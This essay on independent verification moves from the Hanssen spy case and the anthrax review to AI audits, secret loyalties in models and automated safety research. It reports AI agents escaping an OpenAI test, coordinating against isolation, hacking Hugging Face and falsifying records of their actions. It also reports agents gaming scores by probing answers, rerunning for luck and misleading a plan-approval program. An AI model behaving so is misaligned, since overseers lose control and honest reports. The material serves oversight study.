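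She may also understand her own motives less well than she thinks. Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *I'm Sorry Dave* that people may explain a decision with rational-sounding reasons that they honestly believe but that did not lead them to it. A researcher who stopped her analysis when the result pleased her may remember only good reasons for stopping. A check that relies on her to report her own bias will miss any bias she is unaware of.

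The designer also cannot vouch for what she will do in ten years. Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by misusing legitimate access to what it values. Most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining, so even a perfect judgement of their character when they were hired would have missed them. Hanssen, for example, began spying three years after he joined the FBI.

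### The spy who followed the search for himself

Hanssen spied on and off from 1979 to 2001. For much of that time he worked in Soviet counterintelligence, the part of the FBI responsible for catching Soviet spies. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, and his information contributed to the execution of at least three of them.

Popular accounts say that the FBI assigned Hanssen to study leaks he had caused himself. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that he was well placed to follow such work. He became a supervisor in the Soviet Analytical Unit in 1987, while the FBI was trying to explain the loss of its Soviet sources. During this period of his spying, he gave the KGB an FBI report on possible Soviet infiltration.

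Hanssen regularly searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address, and for the places where he left packages for the Russians, to reassure himself that nobody suspected him. In the spring of 1999 he came across the investigation meant to find him and learned that its main suspect was a CIA officer. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone had made an allegation. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have marked Hanssen as someone worth investigating.

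The Inspector General described the FBI's security programme as "based on trust". Hanssen never had to disclose his finances, and the FBI repeated its background check on him only once in 25 years. In such checks, investigators mainly interviewed people the employee had suggested.

The FBI also had to judge whether the spy worked for the CIA or the FBI itself. In 1993 a joint team listed 40 CIA employees who had known about the operations that failed, but made no comparable list for the FBI. In this search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees before late 2000. The investigators became so sure of the CIA officer's guilt that the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report on him, although several senior managers had serious doubts.

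In late 2000 the FBI solved the case when it received information, from outside the investigators' own analysis, that identified Hanssen. Investigators moved him to a post where they could watch him and arrested him in February 2001, after he had left a package for the Russians. The FBI later exonerated the CIA officer, who would have benefited greatly from a routine audit of every employee's searches.

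### Samples from a possible suspect

The FBI faced a different version of the problem in 2001, after someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Few people knew enough about anthrax to help, and some of them worked in laboratories that might have been the source of the spores. One was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, who helped the inquiry and supplied it with samples. The FBI later concluded that he had sent the letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

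Scientists who compare spores from different laboratories need to know that each sample is labeled correctly. A scientist who prepares his own sample can send something else if he is guilty, and even if he is innocent, he cannot prove that he sent the right one. Investigators avoid both problems when they collect the samples themselves.

In 2008, seven years into the anthrax investigation, the FBI asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to review its scientific methods independently. The reviewers worked unpaid and had to meet conflict-of-interest rules, and outside experts reviewed their report before publication, according to the National Academies' *Science alone does not establish source of anthrax used in 2001 mailings*. In 2011 the reviewers questioned the strength of the genetic evidence and, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Review of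 the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI’s Investigation* (2011), found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from.

The reviewers examined only the science, so they neither cleared Ivins nor confirmed his guilt. But without them, the public would have had only the FBI's word for how much its own evidence proved. The headline of KUNC's *FBI faulted for overstating science in anthrax case* (2011) suggests that the FBI's word would not have been enough.

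### Rules for people who might be checking themselves

Four rules reduce the risk that the designer of a check will escape it:

1. Nobody judges their own case. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that officials from the CIA and other agencies take turns in a senior post in the FBI section that hunts for spies. They would have less reason than the FBI's own staff to assume that the spy worked elsewhere.
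2. Different people carry out different steps. Debian accepts executables for its next release only if its own build machines made them. A developer who wanted to slip in an altered executable would therefore need to control those machines too.
3. Nobody has a private exemption. Debian does allow exceptions to its reproducibility rule, but developers have to file a request and explain why they cannot fix the problem, as Gevers added in *Re: bits from the release team* (2026). At the FBI, headquarters staff could easily override the restrictions on secret files that they had no need to see.
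4. Someone else chooses the tests and keeps the records. Go has a public log of published code, so others can tell if an author later changes a version that people already use. Two years after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI still relied on the agents in charge of a case to review who had looked at its files, with no outside auditor.

The designer can still take part under these rules. She probably knows the weak points of her check better than anyone, and she should explain them to the people who run it. But she should not choose the samples, know the dates of surprise inspections or be able to edit the results.

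### Two approvers with the same weakness

Organisations often separate duties by requiring two people to approve an important decision. Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

Now suppose there is a 3% chance of something that corrupts both at once, such as a manager who can threaten them both. Each approver's overall chance of being corrupt is still 5%. The shared cause accounts for three of those five percentage points, so each approver must have about a 2.06% chance of being corrupt for separate reasons when the shared cause is absent (0.02/0.97). The chance that both are corrupt is then:

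0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206² ≈ 0.0304, or about 3%

That is 12 times the figure for independent approvers, even though each approver is as trustworthy as before, so investigating them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

| Approvers who must all agree | All corrupt, if independent | All corrupt, with a 3% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 3.04% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 3.001% |

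A third approver from the same office adds almost no protection. Reducing the chance of a shared cause from 3% to 0.5% helps much more, because it lowers the risk with two approvers to about 0.7%. An organisation should therefore ask who could dismiss both approvers, who pays them, and what software or information they both rely on.

### Hidden loyalties in AI models

In 2026 researchers concerned about secret loyalties proposed similar rules for companies that develop AI models. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names an AI company executive and hostile states as possible beneficiaries.

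A company's published description of how its model should behave would not reveal such a loyalty, just as a compiler's source code may not reveal a hidden change. Questioning the model may not reveal it either. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger gave openly available models narrow secret loyalties. Auditors who could only exchange messages with the models could not tell them from ordinary ones at realistic levels of access. Asking directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the loyalty's broad form.

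The experiment shows that a narrow loyalty can escape this kind of audit, but it is not evidence that any company has put one in a product. The agenda's nearest real example is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

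Wheeler's method has no ready equivalent for AI models. Two training runs with different tools would not normally produce identical models, so a mismatch would not show that anyone had tampered with either. That makes it more important to control who can change a model during training.

*AI Integrity* (2026) considers employees who might misuse their access because of a foreign recruiter, an ideology or a grudge. It argues that executives need particular scrutiny, since they can often override security controls and justify unusual access. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* asks developers to adopt "zero-trust" rules, under which nobody gets access merely because of their position, for everyone who can reach the training process, including executives. These rules would also apply to researchers who build safety tests and to any AI systems that help study their successors.

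The agenda also recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the models they evaluate. Someone with access to a model's training may also be able to tamper with the system that monitors it, so one person could make both fail.

Companies would still need someone who can enforce these rules against the chief executive. If two employees must approve every change to a model but she can dismiss them both, the second approval adds little protection against her, because she can put the same pressure on each of them. At least one approver would have to answer to someone she does not control, such as an independent board member or an outside body.

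## How far can outsiders check AI companies' safety claims?

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes the results of its own safety tests. It may report that the model could not help testers plan a cyberattack, that filters block most dangerous requests, and that staff followed the company's safety policy before the release. The company chose the tests, ran them and decided what to publish, so readers are relying on the word of a company with a great deal to gain from good results. Outsiders can check some of these claims far more easily than others.

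| Claim | What outsiders can check on their own | What only the company can show them |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | How the released model behaves when they test it | How many tests the company ran, and what the model does with its safeguards off |
| Safeguards | Whether they can get a dangerous answer from the public product | Whether the same filters cover the versions that staff and large customers use |
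| Internal practice | Almost nothing | Records, computer logs and employees' accounts |

An outsider can also test a product accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. A company runs many versions of its models at once, and an auditor may examine the safest one. The company may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the test. Or it may protect its public service well but do a poor job of securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters.

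### Ten papers with no outside check

A small pilot study suggests that outsiders seldom check the research behind such claims either. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share that cite such a check runs from 0 to 28%.

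The pilot can't support much more than that. Navaie read and coded the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. He plans a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. His measure also misses later checks, because a paper can't cite a replication published the following year. Nine of the ten papers discussed the limits of their evidence, but authors can list only the weaknesses they know about.

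Navaie separately scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. He describes the scores for independent verification as near zero, but in his table they total 5 out of a possible 16. The papers scored zero for full reporting and for a structured account of uncertainty.

Navaie wants safety researchers to adopt the eight principles as a code of practice. Researchers would publish their plans and materials, report failures and conflicts of interest, and match each claim to the strength of its evidence. They would submit major claims to independent verification, keep data and models usable for others, and invite people to attack their results. They would also keep a register of what they do not know, and state what each result does and does not imply.

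The duties grow with the stakes. A researcher exploring an early idea would only have to label her conjectures, disclose conflicts and list the main uncertainties. If she claimed a method reduced the risk of catastrophe, she would need an independent replication or a hostile test. A company that relied on a claim to justify releasing a model would have to satisfy all eight principles.

Publishing everything could help criminals or competitors, so the code lets researchers black out parts of their material, show it only to vetted outsiders, or release it later. A committee would record what they withheld, why, and when it would review the decision. But the lead researcher sits on the basic version of this committee, and at a company the internal safety team can replace the outside expert. The people with the most to gain from secrecy could therefore outnumber the independent reviewer. Navaie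 asks for a more formal body when a claim will decide whether a company releases a model.

Navaie's best defence against a dishonest author is for a journal or funder to choose by lottery which important claims an independent team must reproduce. If one claim in ten were chosen, a laboratory with 20 unsupported claims would have an 88% chance of facing at least one check, but a laboratory with one would have only a 10% chance. Navaie concedes that a company adopting the code alone would bear costs that its competitors avoided, so he wants journals, funders and regulators to require it. He expects the code to make safety claims easier to inspect and dispute, not to certify that any system is safe.

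### Four levels of assurance

Companies, investors and governments may mean very different things by "AI audit". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors do | What they can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Test one system for a few weeks and largely accept the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in the documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
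| 2 (moderate) | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading its records and interviewing staff | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
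| 4 (very high) | Verify continuously, assuming that the company may be trying to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Only level 4 would come close to stopping a worst-case author. A level 2 auditor would probably notice a careless company, but she has to assume that the records she samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving her. Level 3 rules out most deception, but the paper concedes that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

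When the paper appeared in January 2026, auditors had already carried out a few pilots at level 1, and the paper projected that level 2 would be possible by the middle of the year. It recommended level 1 for all companies with leading models and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced. It described levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. A level 3 auditor has to account for how a company uses all its computing power, which is hard to do reliably, and needs permanent access to everything from training data to internal messages. Level 4 requires records that the company cannot alter even though it owns the machines that keep them, several audit teams that share no tools or sources of information, and probably a government to enforce access. The paper suggested that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if large investments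 began soon, but it described both dates as uncertain.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. Readers may want to discount the paper's view that the world urgently needs auditors, but they have less reason to doubt its account of what auditors would miss, since that account makes auditing look weaker.

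### What the chips could prove

Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI training would need something like level 4, because each would expect the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues mention the United States and China as possible parties and borrow several ideas from arms inspection.

Companies train leading models on many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. In compute accounting, inspectors compare the work those chips could have done with the work the company reports. For example, 10,000 chips running for 100 days provide a million chip-days. If the company can explain only 900,000 of them, inspectors should ask about the other 100,000, which might have gone into a secret model.

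A dishonest company would invent an explanation, so the inspector needs a way to test it. In one proposal, called proof of training, the company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. It gives the inspector hashes of these copies and of the training data before it knows which intervals she will check. She then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If 10% of the intervals were false, a check of 30 would miss all the false ones about 4% of the time. But chips can round numbers slightly differently, so she has to allow small mismatches, and a clever company might hide cheating within that tolerance.

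Chips could also produce evidence through hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a record of the program it ran. The inspector then has to trust the chip, so the paper's plan for level 4 includes taking some chips apart to look for tampering. Neither method would find chips in a building inspectors didn't know about. To find those, the paper suggests unannounced visits and rewards for employees who report undeclared computing power.

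Even a perfect system of this kind could show only that a company had used the declared data to train the model it described. The model might still be dangerous. Warhead inspections have a similar limit, since they show that two objects match but not what either of them is.

Some simpler tools are closer to routine use. Auditors can check whether the public is using the model they tested by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' behaviour. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software that keeps each side's secrets hidden from the other during an evaluation, but only with small systems.

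### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

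METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to run its analysis. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact any nonpublic information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

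The agreed scope left out the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the break-in was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, and METR did not check it.

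OpenAI first invited the team for two days, then asked them back twice to fill gaps, for a total of six days. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra told the newspaper that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over that time, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If the visit had ended after the planned two days, the public would have received a poorer account without being able to tell.

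The investigators also had only six days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI models. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called these models "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed them. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

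METR had asked for much more soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the data that shaped them.

An unpaid evaluator may lose access to a company if it judges harshly, much as a credit-rating agency may lose a client. METR disclosed in a footnote that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators again. These concerns had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions.

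### Promises in September

After the incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for weeks or months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It says each company should have four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports.

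The accord has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, set easy tests and still comply. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

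### Three dismissals

Within days of the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that, by Korbak's account, OpenAI told him only orally and without details that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied.

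KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. The three said they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

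Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI would have had good reason to act if employees had shared its most valuable designs outside the company, and disappearing messages make that suspicion harder to confirm or rule out. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because staff saw colleagues lose their jobs over outside contacts without learning exactly which contacts were not allowed. Evaluators need to talk to employees, who can tell them which records to ask for.

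### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the designs of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to those. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

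METR itself had worked under such a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to stop their review or redact any part of it, and did neither. But readers never see the reviews a company blocks, so a veto can mislead them in the same way as selective publication.

METR published two further reports on Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This public disagreement on an important point is better evidence of METR's independence than any policy statement.

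Readers could not check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His reason may be good, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues include an oversight body that receives the full report and can inspect the audit itself. Such a body would give readers a second opinion without publishing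 the secrets.

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR and three other AI research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments differ a good deal:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months, and will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
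- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask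 to speak to other staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement supports part of the article's criticism.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer reports that his team skipped a safety test. Readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but they would at least know that something was missing. They would not know even that if OpenAI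 could hide its refusals.

Both companies also chose their own evaluators, so even METR's arrangement at Anthropic does not make it a fully independent checker.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain serious incidents to the state. They must disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a model's catastrophic risks, but they do not have to use any. The act protects safety staff who report grave dangers to government authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports.

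New York's RAISE Act is similar. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, both state laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified one. OpenAI says it meets both the California act and the European code through its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

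Congress has not required companies nationwide to report such incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained that reporting was still voluntary. He backs a bill called the FRONTIER Act. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Unlike an embedded evaluator, a court can order a company to hand over documents.

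### A market for licensed verifiers

Some reformers want governments to license private verifiers and have AI companies hire one of them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, outlined such a system in 2023. A government would set the required results, such as a limit on some risk, and the licensed firms would work out how to achieve and check them. Supporters argue that officials cannot hire enough experts or rewrite technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom would benefit from private auditing, make much the same case for it.

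Keller Scholl objects that a market in licensed verifiers rewards speed and low cost. A company with a launch date has reason to prefer a verifier who needs three weeks and $300,000 to one who needs six months and $1 million, provided both licences satisfy the law. Careful verifiers would then lose business, and standards could fall without anyone taking a bribe. Borrowers put similar pressure on credit-rating agencies, as factories in Gujarat did on pollution auditors.

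One remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors, as the Gujarat researchers did when they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues propose somewhat milder measures. They would standardise contracts so that companies could not shop for a favourable auditor, impose waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, and set up an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. For audits at level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

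Supporters can also answer that price competition is harmless, even useful, once every verifier must meet a demanding minimum standard. That works only if the licensing body can tell good verification from bad. In Gujarat, someone could check an audit by returning to the factory and measuring the smoke again. A lenient AI verifier might approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster, and by then other verifiers would have copied its prices.

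The licensing body could get earlier evidence by commissioning models with known hidden flaws, mixing them into a verifier's ordinary work and counting how many of the flaws the verifier finds. A verifier with a 50% chance of catching each flaw would have only about a 5% chance of finding eight or more out of ten. A high pass mark would expose most careless firms, at least for the kinds of flaws that someone already knows how to plant.

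## What changes when the researcher is an AI system?

AI companies now use their models to test and train other models, including their own successors. A safety result may therefore come from an earlier version of the system it describes, or from a copy of that system.

When the researcher is an AI system, the self-referential case takes a new form. A hidden change in a compiler requires a dishonest programmer, but an AI model can have a flaw that nobody intended. It may pass that flaw on to the tests it writes and the successors it trains. Copies of the model share the flaw, so they can't independently check its work. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, lists undermining safety research among the ways the model might cause harm.

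### Nine copies of Claude and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do safety research largely on their own. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which were often wrong. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model was about eight times the size of the weak one, and its main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

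The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, a trained model that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap.

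Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without using the teacher at all.
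- On programming questions, where the model had to judge whether a piece of code worked, agents simply ran the code.
- Agents trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents changed one answer at a time and resubmitted the whole set. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, about 1,000 submissions would reveal every answer.

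Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game, but they had predicted none of this. When they blocked some tricks, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work, because the agents budgeted their attempts under a looser limit. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected the gamed entries and disqualified them. Neither account explains how the researchers detected them, so readers can't estimate how many they might have missed.

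The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks because the agents could submit as often as they liked, which let them practice on the final test. Their best method did recover 94% of the gap when the researchers applied it to mathematics questions, and 47% on programming questions. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one simple version, so a better attempt might succeed.

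### A stricter second attempt

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. They chose these tasks because public benchmarks already measure the behaviour, so they could use a benchmark to tell whether a method worked instead of relying on human judges, who might miss an agent's errors.

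The researchers also restricted what the agents could do. Before each training run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result, much as a scientist preregisters a study. A separate program then scored the trained model, so the agent never saw the test questions. For each behaviour, the researchers kept another benchmark secret from the agents. Models trained with the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark in all ten cases.

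The comparison with people is less clear. Anthropic reported that Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six human researchers' methods closed an average of 20%. But Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and its best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

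The benchmarks could also miss damage to a model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly caused such damage, but their samples were so small that a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten of the chosen methods.

Another copy of Claude read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score by luck, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent had tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result.

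The true number may be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since this model's misbehaviour tends to show in its reasoning. It warns that the same may not be true of future models. Planting known cases of cheating in the records would give a better estimate of how much the monitor misses.

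In the last part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the result doesn't show how the trained model would behave in situations the audit left out.

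### Honest mistakes that reviewers miss

An AI system doing research can mislead people without cheating. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

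An experienced reviewer can catch that mistake. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute are more worried about mistakes that reviewers can't catch. They argue that even if AI agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, companies could end up with convincing but badly wrong assessments of whether their next model is safe.

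Their argument starts with what they call hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people systematically misjudge. Deciding what an honesty test shows about a very capable model is much harder than recognising a bus in a photograph, which also has no precise standard but which people do reliably. Even if the model tells the truth in 10,000 test conversations, someone still has to judge whether it would do so when a lie could give it lasting control over its own training, and nobody can safely test that.

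Scientists have often made poor judgements of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only when experiments and a new theory forced them to. That delay did little harm, but a company that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may discover the error only after releasing it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI researchers to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because companies train models to produce work that people approve of. Suppose 100 of an agent's reports contain an error, and reviewers would catch 90 of them. If the company trains the agent until it stops making the errors that reviewers catch, ten bad reports remain and reviewers will pass all ten. The agent has become more reliable, but a reviewer's approval no longer helps separate its good reports from its bad ones.

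AI agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. More capable agents may eventually offer arguments that no human can follow.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every paper is sound, someone has to combine them into an overall judgement. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). All ten might rely on the same theory of how models acquire their characters.

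Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that the model is scheming, and each paper's reassuring result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, ten such results lower the reader's estimate to about 0.1%. Now suppose the papers all rely on the same theory, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers would look reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. Ten results then lower the estimate only to about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it further.

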